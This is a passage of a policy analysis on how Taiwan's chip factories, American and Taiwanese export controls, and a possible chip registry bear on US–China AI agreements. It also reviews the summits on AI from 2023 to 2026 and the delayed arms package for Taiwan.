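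Taiwan's government has tried to keep the newest technology at home. Late in 2025 Taiwanese officials described an "N-2" rule, under which TSMC's plants abroad would stay two generations behind its most advanced process in Taiwan. TSMC's plans for Arizona mostly fit the rule. When the 3-nanometre plant there reaches volume production in 2027, TSMC should already be making two newer generations in Taiwan, 2-nanometre and A16. The plan to make A16 in Arizona by the end of the decade may not fit. TSMC expects to start making the next generation, A14, in 2028, so A16 would be only one generation behind unless another had followed by then.

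Since TSMC prefers to start new processes near its research staff anyway, the rule may not yet have stopped it from doing anything. Taiwan's government would have to risk a quarrel with the United States to enforce the rule only if Washington demanded a new process in Arizona at the same time as in Taiwan and TSMC was willing.

The opposition fears that the government will give too much away. When TSMC announced its earlier $100 billion expansion in March 2025, the former president Ma Ying-jeou, of the KMT, accused the government of selling the company to Trump as a protection fee. Eric Chu, then the party's chairman, called Lutnick's proposal plunder and said nobody should hollow out Taiwan's silicon shield. They would be right if plants in Arizona gave Americans less reason to intervene, but the experiments with American voters suggest that the plants might instead make Americans care more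 about Taiwan.

The KMT has a partisan interest in making the charge, which closely resembles the Global Times warning about a hollowed-out island, but it may still be sincere. Most Taiwanese people in the Foundation for the People's poll opposed handing over the 2-nanometre process, a far larger share than votes for the KMT. The party can also act on the charge, since it has worked with the smaller Taiwan People's Party to check the government in the legislature. Any Taiwanese government would probably find it difficult to win approval for a deal that moved the newest processes abroad.

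### What each government seems to believe

Washington's belief that dependence on Taiwan is unsafe is the easiest to establish, because two administrations have spent money and political effort on moving chipmaking to the United States. It is much less certain whether the present administration also regards the chips as a reason to fight. Benard and Feith clearly think the chips are a reason to protect Taiwan, but neither was in government when they wrote, and Trump's remarks can be read either way.

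Taipei appears to believe that other countries' need for its chips makes it safer, and that American goodwill matters even more. The investment agreement is fairly good evidence that it values goodwill more, although tariffs forced the choice. The evidence that it sees the need for its chips as protection is mostly speeches, plus a technology rule that has not yet been tested.

Decades of consistent policy are strong evidence that Beijing bases its claim to Taiwan on sovereignty. The October draft is reasonable evidence that Chinese officials also thought TSMC was useful to their own AI companies, at least until the American rule took effect. The danger of denial depends on whether they see the factories as a weakness in the American AI industry that China could exploit, and public statements and trade policy give almost no evidence of that. Intelligence agencies may know more, but without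 their evidence it would be a mistake to treat Beijing's silence on the subject as reassurance or as a sign of a hidden plan.

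## Which AI agreements would involve Taiwan's chip factories

Outsiders can work out what each proposed AI agreement would require of Taiwan's chip factories, even though they cannot tell what Beijing privately thinks about the factories. A promise to warn the other government about an accident would require nothing from TSMC, but a limit on the number of AI chips would be very hard to check without the company.

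### Seven possible agreements

| Agreement | What the United States and China would do | What they would need from Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warn each other when an AI system malfunctions | Nothing |
| Shared methods for testing models | Compare ways of finding dangerous abilities before release | Nothing |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Leave launch decisions to people | Nothing |
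| Limits on misuse by third parties | Make developers and laboratories guard against criminals and terrorists | Little, unless the limits cover who may buy servers |
| Caps on training compute | Limit the computing used to train any one model | Production records, to rule out hidden stocks of chips |
| Chip registry or production monitoring | Record each AI chip and its owner | Access to factories or their records |
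| Relief from export controls | Let Chinese companies buy more chips or have them made abroad | Factory capacity and, before long, Taiwanese export permits |

The two governments could carry out the measures in the first four rows through their own officials, companies and armed forces. They might use an incident channel for an accident near Taiwan, such as a drone collision, but the channel would work the same way whoever had made the drone's chips. A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control has even less to do with the factories. Neither government could easily check that the other was keeping it, and counting chips would not help because a launch system needs little computing power.

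Whether limits on misuse would involve Taiwan is less clear. Most of the work would fall to AI developers, who can make their models refuse dangerous requests, and to the laboratories that handle dangerous biological materials. If the two governments also wanted to stop criminals from buying large numbers of AI servers, they would need help from the companies that build the servers, many of which are Taiwanese.

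Caps on training compute depend on the factories less directly. The compute used to train a model is the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and by the time they run. If an agreement capped training at 10²⁷ operations and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a developer would reach the cap after about 29 million chip-days, or 290 days with 100,000 chips and 96 days with 300,000. Inspectors could check the chips and running time at any data centre they knew about. To rule out a secret one, they would want to compare the number of chips they had found with the number the factories had made.

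A loose cap on AI computing might work without factory records. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that large-scale AI is easy to detect because it needs thousands of chips, often in one place, and a lot of electricity. A government could make detection harder by spreading its chips over many small sites. They also consider enforcing caps by physically limiting how many chips can work together. This would require modified hardware, which TSMC would probably have to make.

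### How American controls reach TSMC

An agreement to relax American export controls would involve Taiwan because those controls already apply to its factories. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Because TSMC uses American machines, Washington can require a licence for a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, even if the chip never enters the United States. Washington does not need the Taiwanese government's consent, and a foundry that disobeyed could lose its American machines and most of its customers.

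The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers these rules. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended the same method to more chipmaking equipment made by foreign companies.

A foundry also needs to know who its real customer is, because a Chinese company can order through a front company elsewhere. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out new checks for foundries and packaging companies, which must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS (2026) describes three ways to do so, which rely on an approved chip designer, an approved packaging company or a designer that meets set criteria for authorisation. Companies apply to join the approved lists, and a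 government committee decides.

The rule of 19 November 2026, which led TSMC to halt affected Chinese orders, made the presumption harder to overcome. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that BIS sharply cut back the fast track through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese firms from using shell companies in third countries. South Korean foundry and packaging companies expect to lose business too, so some of the cost would fall on US chipmaking partners other than Taiwan.

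American control also continues after chips leave Taiwan. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know advanced chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 would reach the threshold. Operators cannot avoid the rule by dividing the chips among linked sites, and it also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers later. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computers in third countries.

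The United States could relax all of these restrictions by changing its own rules, and in January 2026 it relaxed some of them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences covering certain chips. But under the conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter has to certify that making chips for China will not divert "global foundry capacity", meaning production at chip factories, from American customers who want similar or better chips.

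For AI chips, most of that capacity belongs to TSMC. Its packaging lines can't keep up with demand, so an exporter could have trouble making this promise honestly. More generous relief would require either more capacity, most of it in Taiwan for now, or American customers willing to wait. Relief for Chinese designers such as Alibaba would involve Taiwan even more directly, since TSMC would have to accept their orders again.

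### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan's prosecutors cannot bring charges under American export law, and until recently Taiwanese law gave them few grounds for charges either. In June 2026, unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were not a crime in Taiwan, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). The economy ministry responded to reports that it was planning stricter controls and published an updated list of foreign organisations subject to export checks, according to TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026).

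Public Television Service's *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (2026), which covers a legislative hearing on 2 November, reports that China was already on Taiwan's list of restricted destinations for strategic technology. But the restrictions covered only 12 kinds of wafer-making equipment, not chips or important wafer materials, and the law had no matching criminal penalty.

Prosecutors still acted against smugglers. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) describes a case from August involving servers with Nvidia's B300 processors. According to prosecutors, 74 servers reached China, 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. Prosecutors sought the maximum five-year sentence for four of the nine defendants, including an Nvidia manager. Some of the defendants allegedly set up fake websites and falsified information,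 which presumably made it easier to charge them when the export itself was not a crime.

In October, Taiwan's economy minister Kung Ming-hsin said Taiwan planned to add AI servers and advanced chips to its controlled exports. 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026) reports that smuggling them to China would then be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, but that Kung gave no starting date. The penalty would be up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500 or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Kung said some measures would "correspond to American ones" because of commitments in Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States. In early November, Digitimes' *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026) reported that Taiwan also wanted to align its controls with the US foreign direct product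 rule.

At present Washington can let a shipment from Taiwan go ahead by issuing a licence. Under these plans Taiwan would have its own controls on the same goods, so Taipei would have to allow the shipment too. It would probably follow an American decision, given how much it values American goodwill, but it would gain a legal power to delay or refuse. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese think tank wants the government to review American listings before adopting them. If it does, the two countries' controls could differ in places, and American negotiators could not be sure of delivering everything they had offered Beijing in a deal on export controls.

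### Counting chips at the factory

Sastry and colleagues list an international AI chip registry among the ways in which governments could learn who has the means to develop advanced AI. People can copy data and software almost freely, but chips are physical objects from a small number of factories, so officials can count them. A registry that began at the foundry might work in four steps:

1. The foundry reports how many wafers of AI chips it has finished, and inspectors compare the number with machine records and deliveries of blank wafers.
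2. Inspectors record how many dies pass testing and watch the foundry destroy the rest.
3. The packaging plant gives every finished processor a serial number, and inspectors compare the total with the memory it has received.
4. Sellers report the owner of each processor, and inspectors visit data centres to check a sample.

The second step matters because the number of usable chips depends on yield, which outsiders do not know. Suppose a foundry finishes 10,000 wafers a month, each with 60 large dies. If it reports a yield of 70%, the registry should show 420,000 working dies. If the real yield is 75%, the foundry has 450,000 and can divert 30,000 a month without leaving a gap in the registry. After ten months a government could have 300,000 unrecorded chips, enough to exceed the training cap in the earlier example in about three months.

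Counting the failed dies would expose the fraud, because the foundry would have only 150,000 to destroy each month, not the 180,000 its report implied. Inspectors could also check memory supplies. If every processor needs six memory stacks, the 30,000 hidden processors would need 180,000 stacks a month from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Inspectors could get the supply figures without entering Taiwan, but they would still have to find out where the stacks had gone.

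A registry would also have to cover the other advanced foundries, including Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC. Beijing has reason to keep inspectors out of SMIC, since they might see restricted American equipment there and report it to Washington. Factory counts would not include the millions of AI chips already in use, so governments would have to declare those separately. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing out of such schemes, which would make inspectors' work easier. But inspectors would then need to tell wafers for phone chips from wafers for AI chips, and TSMC makes both with the same processes.

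The records would be very sensitive. Yield is one of TSMC's most valuable commercial secrets, and Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring compute could leak commercial and strategic information. Chinese military planners would like to know what share of America's new AI chips still came from Taiwan, so they could judge how much damage an attack on the factories would do. Inspectors could protect this information by publishing only world totals, some months late. Neither government could then use the reports to check the other's chips quickly, so each would have to trust the inspectors to warn it of violations.

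Choosing the inspectors is as difficult as the counting. China would not accept figures from Americans alone. Taiwan is very unlikely to let Chinese officials into its most important factories, and Beijing could present such a visit as a government inspecting its own territory. An international team from countries that both sides trusted would be more acceptable. It could work for a new agency, or for an auditing firm under contract to TSMC and the other foundries. One advantage of the contract is that companies would sign it rather than governments. But the inspectors would still need visas from Taipei and permission to take confidential data out of Taiwan, so the Taiwanese government would have some involvement.

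### Taking part without signing as a state

An agency within the United Nations would face a dispute over Resolution 2758, which gave the People's Republic the Chinese seat in 1971. Beijing argues that the resolution also gave it the right to represent Taiwan, and cites the resolution when opposing Taiwan's participation in UN bodies, even as an observer. The United States rejects that reading.

The dispute over Taiwan's status need not keep international inspectors out. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities since 1971 under an agreement with Washington and Taipei, and treats its relations with the Taiwanese authorities as non-governmental. Beijing has tolerated this arrangement for decades, but it also wants Taiwan not to build nuclear weapons, which the inspections help ensure. It would have less reason to tolerate chip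 inspections if they gave Taiwan a more visible international role.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives Taiwan a fuller role. Any customs territory that runs its own external trade can join, whether or not it is a state. Taiwan joined in January 2002, a few weeks after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". It has the rights and duties of a full member, including the right to bring complaints against other members. A chip registry could use similar wording, because it would deal with production and exports, which Taipei controls in practice.

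But Beijing would have to accept the wording, and its flexibility seems to depend on who governs Taiwan. It let Taiwan attend the World Health Assembly as an observer while the KMT's Ma Ying-jeou was president, and has opposed Taiwan's attendance since the DPP took office in 2016. The WTO formula is a useful legal model, but it isn't evidence that China would accept the same formula for chips now.

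Taiwan is a "Non-Signatory Participant" in Pax Silica, which gives it much less standing than the signatories, and it supports the declaration only through a joint statement with the United States. It can attend meetings, and Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) reports that a deputy minister did so in June. Taiwan similarly backed an international declaration on armed drones in 2016 by issuing its own statement of support, which the American Institute in Taiwan welcomed in *AIT Welcomes Taiwan’s Statement of Support for Joint Declaration*.

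American officials have not attributed Taiwan's absence from the signatories to its political status. In December 2025 the State Department's Jacob Helberg said that Washington did not want to duplicate its existing economic talks with Taipei, and asked for room to handle "sensitive conversations" bilaterally, according to Focus Taiwan. The Stimson Center notes that officials have hinted Taiwan might sign later. BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security* instead describes Taiwan's position as a deliberate part of the design. The European Union has signed even though it is not a state, which suggests that Taiwan's absence reflects political caution about China rather than a legal obstacle.

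WTO membership and Pax Silica both let Taiwan cooperate without settling its status, but only WTO membership gives it obligations that China helped to set and can invoke. China has no part in Pax Silica, which aims partly to reduce its members' dependence on China. The initiative is developing a system called PaxPass, with $50 million from the United States, to verify cargo and speed trusted shipments through customs. PaxPass might help to track chips, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept its records as neutral evidence. For a registry that both Washington and Beijing trusted, Taiwan would need an arrangement between these two, perhaps a separate commitment to admit inspectors. Beijing could decline to recognise that commitment without blocking the visits.

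### Built-in links and added links

Some AI agreements would involve Taiwan because of what they cover. Monitoring the world's output of AI chips requires information from TSMC, so negotiators who want production monitoring have to deal with Taiwan. Other agreements would involve Taiwan only if one side added the link for leverage. For example, Beijing could refuse to open an incident channel until Washington reduced arms sales to Taiwan, even though the channel would work equally well with or without those sales.

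An AI agreement is tied to Taiwan if it could not work without the island's chip factories. This is true of a chip registry, but negotiators could leave Taiwan out of an agreement on testing models. The tie can also give Beijing and Taipei leverage. Once the United States and China needed inspectors in Taiwan, Beijing could hold up the registry over the name Taiwan signs under, and Taipei could ask for security guarantees in return for access.

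Adding a subject can also make a deal possible. In a hypothetical example, a strict agreement on testing is worth 3 to the United States and −1 to China, so China refuses it on its own. Relief from export controls is worth −2 to the United States and 4 to China, so the United States refuses it on its own. Together they are worth 1 to the United States and 3 to China, so both can accept. If China also demands a freeze on arms sales that is worth −4 to the United States, the package falls to −3 for the United States, which refuses it, and China loses a deal that was worth 3.

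The example assumes that both sides keep their promises. If China stopped testing its models properly after receiving chips, the United States could not recover those chips. Washington could reduce this risk by delivering the chips in stages, but the agreement would then depend on Taiwan's factories for as long as it lasted.

### The case for narrow talks

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) rejects this kind of exchange. In his account, the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. He thinks the United States was right to refuse "chips for safety" then and should refuse it again. He also considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition unrealistic and undesirable.

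Singer would limit the talks to the most extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. Experts could compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness before release. They would not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or specialised knowledge, such as in biology, that could increase the danger. AI companies would advise the government on what it could safely discuss.

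He sees a better chance of success than in 2024 because Chinese researchers now work on the same problems. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. Some Chinese experts therefore share American concerns, but the officials who conduct the talks may not. Beijing sent diplomats to the Geneva talks, which was part of the difficulty there.

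One objection to talks on testing is that they omit what matters most. Both governments could learn that a model is dangerous without either being obliged to stop building it. If the main danger comes from two countries rushing to get ahead of each other, neither an incident channel nor a common set of tests will slow them down. Limits on training might, but checking those limits properly would involve the factories. On this view, narrow talks are easy to agree on because they don't restrict the competition, and they might even reassure the public that governments have the problem under control.

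This is a good reason not to expect much from narrow talks, but a weaker reason to refuse them. A cap on training also needs agreed tests, because governments would otherwise have little basis for deciding where to set it or when to raise it. And if a shared test showed that one government's own model could help someone build a biological weapon, that government would have reasons to restrict the model whatever the other did. Narrow talks could do the most good on misuse, since neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have such a weapon.

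The objection is much stronger for loss of control and for the military race. In both cases, one country's restraint may achieve little unless it can verify the other's, which it can't do if each government tests only its own models. If the two governments wait for a settlement over Taiwan before addressing this, they will probably wait indefinitely. They could instead begin to develop factory inspections elsewhere, for example at TSMC's plant in Arizona and an SMIC plant in China. Such a trial would cover only a small part of the world's AI chips and could not support a cap. But it would show whether inspectors can count chips without learning the factory's secrets, and the governments could run it without agreeing on what to call Taiwan.

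## How Taiwan affected US–China AI talks from 2023 to 2026

If an AI agreement doesn't depend on Taiwan's chip factories, Taiwan affects it only if one government makes Taiwan a condition of the deal. The United States and China discussed AI at six main meetings from November 2023 to November 2026. Five were between the countries' presidents, and Xi Jinping raised Taiwan at all five.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Taiwan at the time | Did either side publicly tie the two? |
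|---|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Agreement to hold government talks on AI | Xi told Biden to stop arming Taiwan | No |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views, no agreement | A new Taiwanese president was about to take office | No, but China complained about technology restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Washington had just approved $2 billion of arms | No |
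| Beijing, May 2026 | China announced an AI dialogue | Xi warned of conflict over Taiwan | Not specifically |
| Washington, September 2026 | Super Intelligence Dialogue and incident channel | A $14 billion arms package was on hold | Xi called careful handling of Taiwan a foundation for cooperation in general |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Broad agreement that AI needs "guardrails" | The package was still on hold | Xi warned of "turbulence" in the whole relationship |

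### From California to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023 and agreed to start government talks on the risks of advanced AI and to restore contacts between their armed forces. China had cut those contacts and suspended climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In the Chinese account of the 2023 meeting, Xi called Taiwan the most important and most sensitive issue between the two countries. Biden said that the American "one China" policy had not changed. Neither leader publicly made the AI talks depend on Taiwan, but China had shown in 2022 that it would break off talks on shared dangers over Taiwan.

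The United States and China held AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. China therefore brought chips into the talks but, judging by the two governments' summaries, did not raise Taiwan. Six days later Lai Ching-te became Taiwan's president, and on 23 May China began two days of military exercises around the island. The two countries held no second round while Biden was in office. Tension over Taiwan may have contributed to that, but the two delegations wanted such different things in Geneva that the talks might have lapsed anyway.

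In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control consultations with the United States, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. A month earlier Washington had approved the sale of about $360 million of attack drones to the island. Arms control talks are a close parallel to talks on AI risk, since both concern a danger the two countries share and neither requires anything from Taiwan. If a sale that small could end arms control talks, a much larger one could plausibly end AI talks. But China probably gave up little that it wanted, since it had far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, was building more, and had shown little interest in discussing limits. The arms sales allowed it to leave the talks and blame Washington. The suspension is good evidence that China will give up talks it does not value, but weaker evidence that it would give up talks it wanted to continue.

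Four months later, with the arms control talks still suspended, Xi agreed with Biden in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Three weeks earlier, Washington had approved about $2 billion of arms for Taiwan, including air defence systems. Xi objected to American support for Taiwan and named the island first among four "red lines", but he still endorsed the statement on nuclear weapons. Of the six meetings, this one provides the best evidence that AI diplomacy can survive a large arms sale. The evidence is limited because China gave up nothing by endorsing the statement, which created no inspections or further meetings, and Biden had only two months left in office.

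### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. In a closed meeting, Xi Jinping told him that disagreement over Taiwan could put relations on a dangerous path and even lead to conflict, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in The Standard's *Trump lauds biggest summit as Xi talks tackle trade Iran* (2026). Beijing still offered talks on AI at the summit and announced that the two governments would hold them.

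CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) found Xi's remarks on Taiwan largely consistent with earlier Chinese statements. It judged that Beijing wanted to prolong the trade truce, head off new tariffs and export controls, and get Washington to restrain Taiwan. On this reading, an AI dialogue helped China keep relations calm, whatever its officials thought about AI.

Opinions differ on how much the May summit achieved on AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said it had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. In a later headline, The Next Web said the presidents' AI talks had "produced nothing". The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, noted that neither side had announced new tariffs or export controls, and that the structure of the relationship had not changed. An announcement of future talks is a small result, and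 Beijing had little reason to demand anything on Taiwan in exchange.

### Washington, September 2026

The September talks quickly produced more. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. The next day, according to Phoenix TV, Bessent told the US broadcaster CNBC that both sides had agreed to open a line for such incidents. China publicly confirmed the agreement that week.

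A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue, Wallstreetcn reports, and said that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had led it within the mechanism for economic and trade consultations. That description leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva, perhaps because the foreign ministry had led the Chinese side there. Moving the talks into the trade channel may have helped keep Taiwan out of the discussion, since He and Bessent mainly negotiate over tariffs and market access. But it also made trade negotiators responsible for discussing AI risk, so if a future AI agreement becomes tied to another issue, chip sales or tariffs seem more likely than Taiwan.

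Trump and Xi then met at the White House on 24 September. They agreed to create the incident channel and established what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has explained what would count as an incident. By mid-November, they also had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

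The main limits on the agreement came from Washington and had nothing to do with Taiwan. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Given these views, the US government would probably have agreed to no more than an incident channel and a dialogue even if Taiwan had not been in dispute.

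At the same meeting, Xi came closer to explicitly linking AI to Taiwan than either side did at any other meeting in the series. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he asked the United States to handle Taiwan cautiously "so as to lay a solid foundation for China-U.S. strategic cooperation". That cooperation presumably includes AI, but Xi had discussed AI separately just before and attached no condition to it. He seems to have been warning that a crisis over Taiwan could damage the rest of the relationship, which would be true even if he had no plan to use the AI talks as leverage.

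### Did the dialogue meet in November?

The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and China said it would take place in November. Bessent had told CNBC that senior officials would discuss AI again in Shenzhen, where leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum were due to meet. On 10 November he said he expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to discuss keeping human judgment in command. A week later, the day before the APEC summit opened, EconoTimes still described the AI talks as due.

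Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails, and that Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into a definition. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), wrote that Trump gave no details of the guardrails and that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

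These details all concern a conversation between the presidents. Neither government appears to have published a date, participant list or results for a separate session of the dialogue. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may have decided that the presidents' conversation was enough. As of early December, the claim that the dialogue met on schedule remains unconfirmed.

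If the session was delayed, the dispute over chip export controls would be a more obvious explanation than Taiwan. The American rule that led TSMC to halt advanced orders from many Chinese chip designers took effect on the day the presidents met. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs among the main tests of the improved relationship. A disagreement over who would staff the channel could also have caused a delay.

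### How the two governments' accounts differ

After each summit, both governments publish readouts, official summaries of what the leaders said and agreed to. The American and Chinese versions differ most on Taiwan.

The White House left Taiwan out of its May fact sheet, although the subject had reportedly been prominent in the private talks (The Federal, *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals*). It left Taiwan out again in September (Focus Taiwan, *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks*, 2026). Trump and Xi also ignored reporters who asked whether they had discussed the island (Focus Taiwan, *Trump, Xi mum when asked if Taiwan discussed in White House talks*, 2026). The American documents hardly mention Taiwan, so anyone who relied on them would conclude that the AI talks had nothing to do with it.

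China's documents do mention Taiwan, but only in the foreign ministry's summary of what Xi told Trump in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of what the two sides had agreed, has items on AI, tariffs, drugs and two giant pandas, but none on Taiwan. If Trump had promised something on Taiwan in return for the AI dialogue, Beijing would have had good reason to publicise it. The absence of such a promise from the list suggests that he made none, or made one on condition that it stayed private.

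The two governments also use different names for the AI agreement. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list calls the body covered by the agreement the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless if officials know what they are meeting about, but it shows that one government's account of an agreement is weak evidence on its own. Xinhua's version of Trump's remarks calls for the same caution. In its Chinese-language report of the September meeting, Trump says that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more, which is warmer than what he was saying at home about guardrails.

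In September, Xi asked the United States to keep to its "correct position" of opposing Taiwanese independence. American governments have usually said that they do not *support* independence, which leaves open the possibility that Beijing and Taipei might agree on it peacefully. After the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua reported that Trump had said the United States does not support Taiwan independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). So even in China's own account, Trump used the traditional wording, not the stronger wording Xi had asked for. The AI dialogue had gone ahead in the meantime, which suggests that Beijing had not made the new wording a condition of it.

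Trump's statement still mattered to Beijing because his State Department had removed the phrase about not supporting independence from its public fact sheet on Taiwan in February 2025, and hearing it from the president would reassure Chinese officials. But Biden had said the same thing to Xi, so it is hard to treat Trump's statement as a new concession in return for progress on AI.

### The delayed arms package

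On the public record, the AI talks advanced in 2026 while the dispute over Taiwan did not change. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) likewise described September as producing a new AI dialogue but no resolution on Taiwan. Washington was holding back a very large arms sale to Taiwan throughout, which makes it harder to conclude that the two subjects can be kept apart.

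News reports refer to two American arms packages for Taiwan, one worth $11 billion and the other $14 billion. According to ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, the United States approved the $11 billion package at the end of 2025 and is carrying it out. The $14 billion package, which includes missiles, air defence systems and anti-drone weapons, has stalled. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reports that Congress approved it in January and that it has since been waiting for the president to act. A third figure, almost $30 billion, is the value of American weapons that Taiwan has ordered but not received.

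Trump has said that the $14 billion sale could be a "negotiating chip" with Beijing, and that he discussed arms sales with Xi earlier in 2026. Those discussions are in tension with the American assurance to Taiwan in 1982 that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing on arms sales. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) urged Trump to say clearly that arms sales would follow Taiwan's needs and American law and would not serve as leverage. The think tank is sympathetic to much of Trump's programme, so it probably made this appeal because it saw some risk that he would trade them.

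The timing of the summits is also consistent with a political delay. In August, China hawks were pressing Trump to approve the arms package before Xi's visit, according to The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026), but he did not. After the visit, analysts in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) said that he might keep waiting because he and Xi were due to meet twice more that year. In late October, eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026) reported that Taiwan was still waiting for the sale, and this was still the case at the time of the Shenzhen summit.

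The delays in US arms sales to Taiwan may instead reflect a shortage of weapons. American factories cannot make enough of some kinds, which the US military has also been using in its war with Iran. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence expert, told the Associated Press that the delays were not political. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has said that arms sales to any country need the same careful consideration. Taiwan's defence minister maintained in September that American sales were unchanged, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026), though he depends on those sales and so had a strong reason to say this.

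Politics is at least part of the reason Trump has not approved the arms package for Taiwan, since he has himself described it as a negotiating chip. A shortage of missiles might also make a president hesitate to promise more, but production limits explain late deliveries much better than they explain the lack of approval. Taiwan already waits years for weapons it has bought, and approving another sale would mainly give it a place in the queue.

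### Restraint as a hidden link

If Beijing wanted Washington to hold back the arms and Washington was already doing so, Xi had no need to threaten the AI talks, and the readouts would show almost no sign of a link between Taiwan and the talks. Xi's words in Shenzhen fit this possibility. Xinhua quoted him as saying that the United States "must keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan. The word "keep", which some headlines dropped, suggests that he was fairly content with what Washington was doing, and the arms delay was the most visible thing it was doing that Beijing wanted. But one word in a translated summary is weak evidence, and Xi may just have been polite to a guest.

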